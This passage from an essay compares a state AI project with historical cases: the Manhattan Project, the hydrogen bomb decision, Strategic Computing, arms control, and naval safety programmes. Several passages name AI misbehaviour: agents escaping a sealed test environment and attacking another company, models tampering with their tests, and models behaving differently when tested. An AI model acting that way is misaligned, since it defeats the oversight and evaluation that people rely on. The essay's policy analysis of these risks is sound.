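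Franck's committee urged the War Department to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use against Japan. It expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. It argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, and that a larger arsenal would not make the country safe, since an outnumbered enemy might be tempted to strike first. The committee thought that even people who saw no hope of an international agreement should want to delay the race, because rivals would work less hard while unsure that a bomb was possible.

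These forecasts, by scientists who disagreed with official policy, were more accurate than that of General Groves, who ran the project. The committee gave other countries three or four years to overcome the American head start, while Groves had thought the Soviet Union might take 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The Chicago scientists also had a way to reach the government. Arthur Compton, who oversaw their laboratory, wanted scientists to take part in the decision (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), and he sat on a four-man Scientific Panel that advised senior officials. Within days of the Franck Report, the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but its members saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use (Scientific Panel, 1945). In July, 70 scientists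 signed a petition by Szilárd asking that Japan first have a chance to surrender, but it never reached President Truman. The public could not read the Franck Report until 1946, and then only in a censored version. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with the original.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The project's leaders were more careful about a danger that would have killed them too. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Several physicists, including Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*.

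Konopinski, Teller and a colleague wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. Even so, at the worst temperature they considered, the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, and no bomb then planned could heat it that far. They still recommended more work on the question, because they had few experiments to rely on.

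In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races to superintelligence, which is 50,000 times Compton's threshold. Bethe disputed Compton's account because the physicists had found a reaction that could do this impossible and had never calculated odds, so Compton may have arrived at the threshold partly in hindsight.

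The episode is good evidence that a secret wartime project can take the risk of a shared catastrophe seriously. But a few physicists could resolve the question by calculation while everyone else kept working, so the project did not have to slow down in its supposed race with Germany. An AI project with an ambiguous safety test could not resolve it that way and might have to pause for months. The Manhattan Project's calculations were also checked only by its own scientists. American designers later overlooked a reaction in the fuel of a bomb tested in 1954, which exploded with two and a half times the expected force.

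### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union's atomic test in August 1949 gave the United States a nuclear rival. A debate followed over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel. Designers can make such a bomb more powerful almost without limit by adding cheap fuel. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss traced the debate to a memorandum he had sent his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, after Truman announced the Soviet test.

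The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's scientific advisers under Oppenheimer, met in October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The same report called for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons as such. Six of the eight members present wanted an unqualified promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it could become a weapon of genocide, that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was a sufficient answer if the Soviet Union built it anyway. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to make the same promise, and thought the United States would probably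 detect a test by anyone who broke it.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. In November 1949 its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum of the facts that all five members accepted (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). They agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon about as fast as the United States could, and that by 1956 it might add little to the area that American bombs could destroy. Ships could deliver it to American ports, so it might leave the United States more exposed than its rival. About ten explosions might also pollute the atmosphere dangerously, but the commission was still waiting for even a tentative answer on this.

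The members disagreed about what to do. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret and go ahead with the bomb if that failed, and Dean warned that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Henry Smyth preferred to refuse for now, partly because the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a crash programme.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) held that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable". Senator Brien McMahon pressed for the bomb in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, asked whether the Russians could build it, and concluded that the United States had no choice. He told the public in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for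 international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he ordered that no further official information be released without his approval.

The intelligence about the Soviet programme was sound. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less advanced one nine months later and a comparable bomb in 1955. But that does not settle whether Truman chose well. Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories and so was not a natural opponent of the bomb, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which supports the committee's claim that the country could deter an attack without the new weapon.

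American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York's argument is therefore mainly that the United States could safely have waited to see what the Soviet Union did. Nobody tried Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which would have tested Soviet intentions while requiring the United States to give up little.

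Officials heard the dissent in full before the decision, which Szilárd's petition had not achieved. In 1954 a security board examined Oppenheimer on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recorded that the board's lawyer pressed him on the words "never be produced" in the committee's report until he agreed that the committee had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. The commission then withdrew his clearance. Because the government had asked for the advice that was later held against him, any later adviser could see the risk of giving an unwelcome answer.

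### The missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

The missile gap, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model, was a much larger error. In 1958 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled that in August 1961 the head of the US bomber and missile force believed the Soviet Union already had 1,000. It had four, and in September satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25.

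The American programme did not shrink to match. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw most of the build-up, admitted that year that the country would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had resisted the air force, which wanted several times as many missiles. But John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap, and by the time better intelligence showed that the gap did not exist, the armed forces, Congress and the manufacturers all expected a large force.

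The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can break a promise of restraint on a large scale when nobody can check. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its work under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little idea of its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

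Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991, where he found no weapons programme. American counter-intelligence officers had earlier fed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work, which may have helped create the belief. Some Soviet officials may also have found it convenient. Nobody could challenge it in public, since the Soviet programme did not officially exist.

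### Strategic Computing, a state AI programme

The closest precedent for a national AI project began in October 1983, when DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, set out to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and estimated a total of about $600 million over five years. By 1993 the programme had cost just over $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman's history, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before they finished. The official who first cancelled the contract reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one.

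This time the rival was mainly Japan, whose government had announced the Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, with machine translation as a leading aim. Roland and Shiman found that the project worried many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did. President Reagan was already raising military research spending, and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that advances in chips, computer design and AI could now be combined. American researchers saw the Japanese project partly as a threat and partly as a way to get money for work they already wanted to do.

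Kahn planned the programme as a pyramid. Better research tools and networks would lead to better chips, which would make faster computers possible, and these would run programs for vision, speech and reasoning. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for that without visible military products. His staff therefore put three applications at the top, chosen to intrigue the armed services, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*.

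DARPA's planners worried about machines that were too rigid. They described a radar that was supposed to track every aircraft but lost a group of four when they suddenly flew off in different directions. Engineers at home needed several days to write a fix and fly it to the front. The planners wanted computers that could adapt without such help, including vehicles that could carry out attack missions with complete autonomy. They expected people to rely almost completely on automated systems for defence against nuclear missiles, because there would be so little time to react.

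The planners said little about how people would keep control of such machines. They noted that commanders worried about what autonomous systems might do as peace turned into war, but none of their eight criteria for choosing applications dealt with control. The closest one required testing the technology at realistic scale, so that it did not behave unexpectedly when engineers enlarged a laboratory model. Outside the government, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned about autonomous weapons and suspected a link with Reagan's missile defence programme. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of the link, and the group had turned to other concerns by the late 1980s. DARPA never had to answer the group's main objection because the machines were not capable enough to be dangerous.

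The self-driving vehicle had the most public failures. Time reported that it confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections, and that its vision system would need a computer about ten times as fast as the best supercomputers. By November 1987 it could average 14 kilometres an hour on a road and steer round plastic bins at up to 8. That summer it had become the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country on a route it chose itself. But the contractor, Martin Marietta, was supposed to be trying new methods from the universities, and it spent much of its time finding existing ones that would work for the next demonstration.

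DARPA listened to technical criticism. The day after the 1987 demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team was building a rival vehicle, complained to a visiting panel that demonstrations were driving the programme. DARPA soon dropped the vehicle's performance targets and ended its development. Kanade's complaint helped the programme's managers use their money better, so it was much easier to accept than a warning not to build the technology at all.

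Other parts of the programme did better. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their targets, and the navy got two useful planning systems. Computers with many processors running in parallel became practical, though they remained hard to program. Supporters credit one late addition, a system for planning military transport, with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the money the programme had spent on AI. But DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant before it was finished, and nobody combined the separate advances into general machine intelligence.

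Strategic Computing changed course because its technology disappointed, and Japan's progress had little to do with it. Japan's project never overtook American computing, and the American lead in AI grew over the decade. Roland and Shiman report that even some supporters of the American programme thought Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers had stopped expecting machine intelligence and moved the money towards building very fast computers for scientific problems. The programme ended in June 1993 without any public review of what had gone wrong.

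DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had unstable management, which weakens the idea that a state would manage AI development more steadily than a company. DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, during the programme's ten years, and Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to give the work a single management plan. Public oversight was more effective, though on a narrower matter. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for favouring two computer manufacturers, and the head of the responsible office lost his job that August.

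In 1983, AI had not reached what Levin and Maas call the runway. Money could buy faster computers, but nobody knew which discoveries would produce machine intelligence, so nobody could plan them. A government that started today would have much better technology and far more private research to build on, so Strategic Computing is a poor guide to whether a national project would succeed now. It is better evidence of why governments start such projects, since a foreign competitor and eager researchers were enough to launch this one before anyone knew whether it could work.

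### When states held back

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His officials had concluded that the weapons were slow to take effect, depended on the weather and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, also argued that the United States would be foolish to perfect a cheap weapon that weaker countries could copy. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep at least some of the programme, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not support them.

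Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its own programme. The United States could tolerate this because the Soviet weapons never threatened its ability to retaliate. A government that expected superintelligence to give its first possessor a decisive advantage would find it much harder to stop developing it unilaterally.

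In the test ban treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had reached children's milk and turned public opinion against testing, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before. Each side could also detect the other's forbidden tests from outside its territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States wanting seven.

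The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, so it did much more to protect public health than to slow the arms race. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs by promising to keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A similar agreement on AI might ban the most visibly dangerous experiments while each country kept making its systems more capable.

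South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. The main threat that had justified them was disappearing as Soviet-backed Cuban troops left Angola, which bordered South African-ruled Namibia. The outgoing white government may also have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. This is a rare case of a programme ending when the threat did, though South Africa had no nuclear rival and badly wanted to end its international isolation.

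In all three cases leaders gave up something they could do without. The test ban also depended on each side's ability to catch the other cheating, much as the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan would predict. States racing to build superintelligence would probably meet neither condition, because they would believe it mattered more than any other weapon and would struggle to see what was happening inside each other's data centres.

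### The limits of historical comparison

These cases are few, and historians have studied them partly because something dramatic happened. Far fewer people write about Sweden, which worked towards an atomic bomb for years and quietly gave up in the 1960s. Most of the well-documented cases are American, because American archives are more open. The cases are also not fully independent, since the same small group, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, took part in both the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb debate.

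History also lacks the most important comparison, because no private company has built a nuclear arsenal on its own account. We therefore can't know whether a company would have stopped when Germany did. Nor can the historical record include a catastrophe that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to write about it. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) similarly complains that people choose comparisons with reassuring endings. The nuclear arms race is an example, because its managers avoided disaster and the West "won the Cold War".

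Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She wrote in September, after the US energy secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, since both technologies let one person make enormous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

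Gibbons's other main objection is that nuclear weapons look much easier to keep under control than advanced AI. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons and try to prevent their unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as possible. AI systems can also act by themselves. Gibbons describes a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

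These objections apply less to a national project than to companies. A state that owned its models could lock them away and sell nothing, and its leader would face at least some of the checks that Gibbons lists. But the escape in July would be just as worrying in a government laboratory, because guards and fences are designed to stop people. Gibbons gives a strong reason not to expect nuclear safeguards to work on AI. Her objections do less to weaken the evidence that officials continued their programmes after a threat had faded and withheld information from their own scientists, because neither behaviour depended on the physics of the bomb.

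## How safely military organisations have handled dangerous technology

By the end of 2024, the US Navy's nuclear reactors had run for a combined total of more than 7,600 years, according to Naval Reactors (2025), the office in charge of them. By the government's account, no reactor accident in that time harmed anyone. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews used Patriot air-defence missiles in 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them. Both services had strict discipline and long experience of lethal machines, so being an armed force does not by itself make an organisation careful. Researchers have two main theories about what does.

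### Two theories of accidents

High-reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to avoid the disasters people expected of them. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, rolling deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. Although the ship has a steep formal hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck has a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers do not punish sailors who halt operations by mistake, and they often publicly praise those who were right to do so.

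Rochlin and colleagues partly credited aircraft carriers' safety to the constant turnover of their crews. Because new people keep arriving, nearly everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another, which guards against complacency. The turnover also makes practice at sea essential, since no manual explains how to run the whole ship. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

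Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, looks for the causes of accidents in the design of the technology. It concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody planned for, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Tight coupling requires central control, but complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and act on it. *Machine Failing* explains that, according to the theory, these needs are incompatible, so such systems will sometimes fail however good their staff are.

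Carrier crews seem to meet both needs by switching between hierarchy and open argument. But *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The forces appeared to have an excellent safety record, but formerly classified archives revealed a series of close calls. The abstract of a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe such organisations can be. Backup devices often add hidden flaws that make several of them fail together. When one system breaks down, others quickly fail too. People inside the organisation also protect their own interests, which limits how much they learn from accidents.

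An organisation's response to faults it already knew about is more useful evidence of how safely it handles dangerous technology than its close calls are. Close calls can't settle the disagreement over its safety, because one side can credit the safeguards and the other can credit luck.

### Reactors and submarines

Admiral Hyman Rickover set up the Navy's reactor programme in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an order, which Congress later wrote into law, to preserve the powers he had built up. The director is a four-star admiral with authority in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and is therefore hard to overrule. The eight-year term also makes it hard for opponents to wait for a replacement.

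*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (2003), given to a House committee, describes how the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme worked under Bowman, its director at the time. He interviewed every officer candidate himself. Engineers put their recommendations in writing, and everyone with a stake in the matter had to record whether they agreed. If they disagreed, the staff brought both sides to Bowman, who gave the minority view the same weight as the majority's. His senior managers had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. The current director told senators in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that he still interviews hundreds of candidates in person.

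The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* reports that the US Navy's nuclear-powered ships have travelled over 179 million miles without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. The government is reporting on itself, but a serious leak in one of the 150 or so foreign ports that admit these ships would have been hard to hide.

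In 2003 the US Navy had 103 reactors, the same number as the American power industry. The industry had suffered partial meltdowns at the Fermi 1 plant in Michigan in 1966 and at Three Mile Island, while the Navy had suffered none. This is about the closest historical comparison between a state and private companies running the same dangerous technology, although naval reactors are much smaller. The Soviet navy had a far worse record than the American one. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine in 1985 killed ten people. The American record is therefore better evidence about one unusual programme than about how safely states in general handle dangerous technology.

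Even a perfect safety record does not rule out some risk of an accident. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its chance in each trial is below about 3/n. For the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years, that upper limit is about 1 in 2,500 per reactor per year. At that rate, the 97 reactors the Navy now operates would still have an accident about every 26 years on average.

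The Navy's submarine rules came out of a disaster. On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, described what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and cut off propulsion. Ice then blocked the pipes that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks. (The shutdown helped to sink the ship, but it does not count as a reactor accident.)

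The Navy had evidence of the first fault, although the chain of failures looks like a normal accident. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During the ship's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, the ship would have had more than 400 substandard joints.

In June 1963 the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies a submarine's ability to keep water out and return to the surface. Nobody can certify work without a record that proves its quality, even if the work was done well. NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, traces some metals back to the quarry. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but only separate technical authorities can waive a safety requirement. A separate safety office audits everyone.

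From 1915 to 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost another 13 by 2003. It lost only one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, and that submarine had not been certified under SUBSAFE, the safety programme the Navy started in 1963. Better technology probably explains part of the improvement, but the change is too large and sudden to dismiss as evidence that SUBSAFE worked.

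Success later weakened the programme. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had grown complacent and had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Audits by a newly independent safety office helped expose the problem before it sank a submarine. Staff now attend annual training, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The US Navy's reactor programme and SUBSAFE organise authority differently. Rickover's successors run the reactors and are also responsible for their safety, and Bowman argued against leaving safety to a separate department. In SUBSAFE, people who have to meet a deadline do not control the safety standards. In both programmes, though, someone with deep technical knowledge can keep a ship in port.

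### Bombers, alarms and locks

No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but the close calls are less reassuring. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that a war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

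On 21 January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule, an American base in Greenland, after a crew member put seat cushions too close to a heating vent. Six of the seven men aboard survived. The plane crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base, and the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The bombs' designers had tried to prevent such a blast from starting a nuclear explosion, and they succeeded.

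The bomber was flying there as a backup to Thule's radar, which watched for Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew was supposed to report whether the base had been attacked. Sagan discusses the crash in a chapter on redundancy because the extra safeguard had created a new danger. If the plane had hit the radar, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have in a surprise attack.

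The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland in 1968. It had continued the flights after an accident two years earlier, when a B-52 collided with a tanker plane over Spain and four hydrogen bombs fell out.

Parts of the armed forces also resisted locks on nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry guarding them. Weapons scientists proposed a lock that would disable a bomb until someone entered a code from higher command. Commanders objected that the lock might fail or that the code might arrive too late. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, but American missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer,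 wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes would not slow down a launch, but the Air Force has denied this.

A lock on a nuclear weapon makes unauthorised use less likely, but it could also cause an authorised launch to fail. Officers responsible for deterrence worried more about a failed launch, so civilians had to insist on the locks. Officers would probably raise the same objection to an off switch for a military AI system, since an enemy might learn how to use it.

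### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot was one of the first American weapons that could choose targets and fire with little human involvement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. On 23 March 2003 one battery's software wrongly classified a British Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The battery fired, killing both airmen. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy system and fired at the battery, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

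The Patriot made two mistakes in 11 engagements, an error rate of 18 percent. *Machine Failing* also counts the F-16, which makes it three in 12. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so the Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. It engaged just nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. When friendly flights outnumber targets by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare mistakes will make up a large share of the engagements. The same problem would affect any AI system that searches a large amount of harmless activity for a few threats.

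The Army had plenty of warning that the Patriot air defence system could misidentify aircraft. Its system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but crews were not trained to deal with this. The prevailing culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that he wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on such automation, but it had no effect. The Army was pleased with the Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, and later reduced its crews' training and experience.

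The second shootdown happened partly because of a new precaution. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile had no real target and hit the F/A-18 instead. Perrow's theory explains this sequence well, but it does not explain why warnings were ignored for 11 years, when a high-reliability organisation is supposed to act on them.

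*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system. It concludes that training and doctrine can make this kind of overreliance more or less likely, even when the technology is similar. But in July 1988 the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS *Vincennes* also shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

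Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because many accidents begin in procurement. An engineer with combat experience had urged RCA, the company developing Aegis, to display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not, so crews had to work out the rate in their heads or on paper. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. A study of military aviation mishaps found that developers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety while still working out the concept, usually long before operators see the product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI weapons and recommends that the government certify them before it awards the contract.

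Closer contact between programmers and users can help. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, users told the Air Force's own software unit what they needed, and the unit repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. A state-owned AI project could work this way, whereas a government that buys a finished model would inherit the developer's training decisions.

### Would the same caution work for advanced AI?

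Several advantages helped the Navy succeed. Engineers knew how the equipment could fail, mistakes came to light quickly, someone had the authority to stop work, and safety helped the mission. A state project to develop advanced AI would lack some of these advantages.

SUBSAFE's engineers can list the pipes, valves and welds that keep water out of a submarine and allow it to surface, but nobody has a comparable list for a large AI model. Developers know some ways that models fail, such as tampering with the tests they are supposed to pass, but a more capable model may fail in ways that earlier ones could not. The Navy also keeps a class of submarine for decades, which gives it time to learn the class's faults, while AI developers often replace their best models within a year.

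Aircraft carrier crews find out within seconds whether a landing went wrong, and they get many chances a day to improve. Nuclear commanders had no such practice at avoiding an accidental war. Everyday AI errors are more like bad carrier landings, because huge numbers of people use AI and notice when it goes wrong. Companies have an advantage in correcting these errors, since a secret national project would have far fewer users to learn from. Neither kind of developer would get useful feedback from a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

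A government could probably create an independent authority more easily than it could meet the other conditions. The civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have binding powers, and experience from the reactor programme suggests it should also have a long fixed term and a large technical staff. Expertise alone is not enough, since Hawley had it in 1992 and could not change how the Army used a single battery. But Reagan and Congress gave Rickover's successors their protected position after three decades of success. An AI board would have to ask for such powers without a record of success, and it would need them most when the project was being rushed.

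Some safety precautions help a military carry out its mission, while others get in the way. Navies have reason to make submarines safe because a sunken submarine is useless and a reactor leak would close foreign ports to the fleet. An AI weapon that ignores orders is also useless, so a military developer has good reason to work on obedience. A long pause for testing is more like a lock on a nuclear bomb, because it reduces readiness every day and has no visible result when it works. Officers accepted the locks slowly and under civilian pressure, and there is little reason to expect them to accept pauses more readily.

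### AI and defence safety standards

Even a cautious government has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) compares the AI industry's approach to this decision with that of established safety engineering. It traces the established approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Democratic institutions decide how much risk society will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within that limit.

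For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. A 1 percent chance of an accident that killed everyone, spread over ten years, comes to about 1,000 expected deaths a year per million, which is ten times his limit.

Engineers rate protective systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest "safety integrity level", a system may fail up to once in ten times, and at the highest, no more than once in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that an AI safeguard met the highest standard. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently.

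Khlaaf and Myers West find no such numbers in the AI companies' safety frameworks. The companies speak of preventing "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or saying how unlikely it must be. They also use the term "safety case" for general-purpose models, although in defence it refers to one application in a defined environment. An official who knows the older meaning might approve a model in the mistaken belief that it had been assessed to the defence standard.

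The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the group tested the models' general abilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments. They blame the belief that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. If they are right, the armed forces have better safety standards than AI companies but are setting them aside to compete with China.

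Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, and think talk of it has helped companies to avoid ordinary safety engineering. Their comparison does not depend on that view. A problem that is harder to resolve is that their standards require engineers to identify failures and measure how often they occur, which nobody can yet do for loss of control. A regulator who applied the standards strictly would not certify any advanced AI system, an outcome that many people who worry about existential risk would welcome.

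### What accident records leave out

Secrecy limits which accidents researchers can study. A false alarm in a command centre is easier to conceal than a lost submarine, and Sagan found his cases only because the US government had opened its files. The Soviet Union hid its 1985 refuelling explosion for years. A secretive organisation can therefore look safer than an open one that has had fewer accidents. For the same reason, a secret AI project could wrongly look safer than a company whose customers publish its mistakes.

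Rochlin and colleagues studied aircraft carriers because they seemed unusually reliable, while Sagan looked for close calls. Neither set of cases is a fair sample of military organisations, so we cannot use these records to estimate how often a new state project would be as safe as Rickover's.

The US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, after 129 people died in the sinking of the USS Thresher in 1963. An AI project would have to get its precautions right before any loss of control. The Manhattan Project's physicists managed this when they calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they could rely on a well-tested theory.

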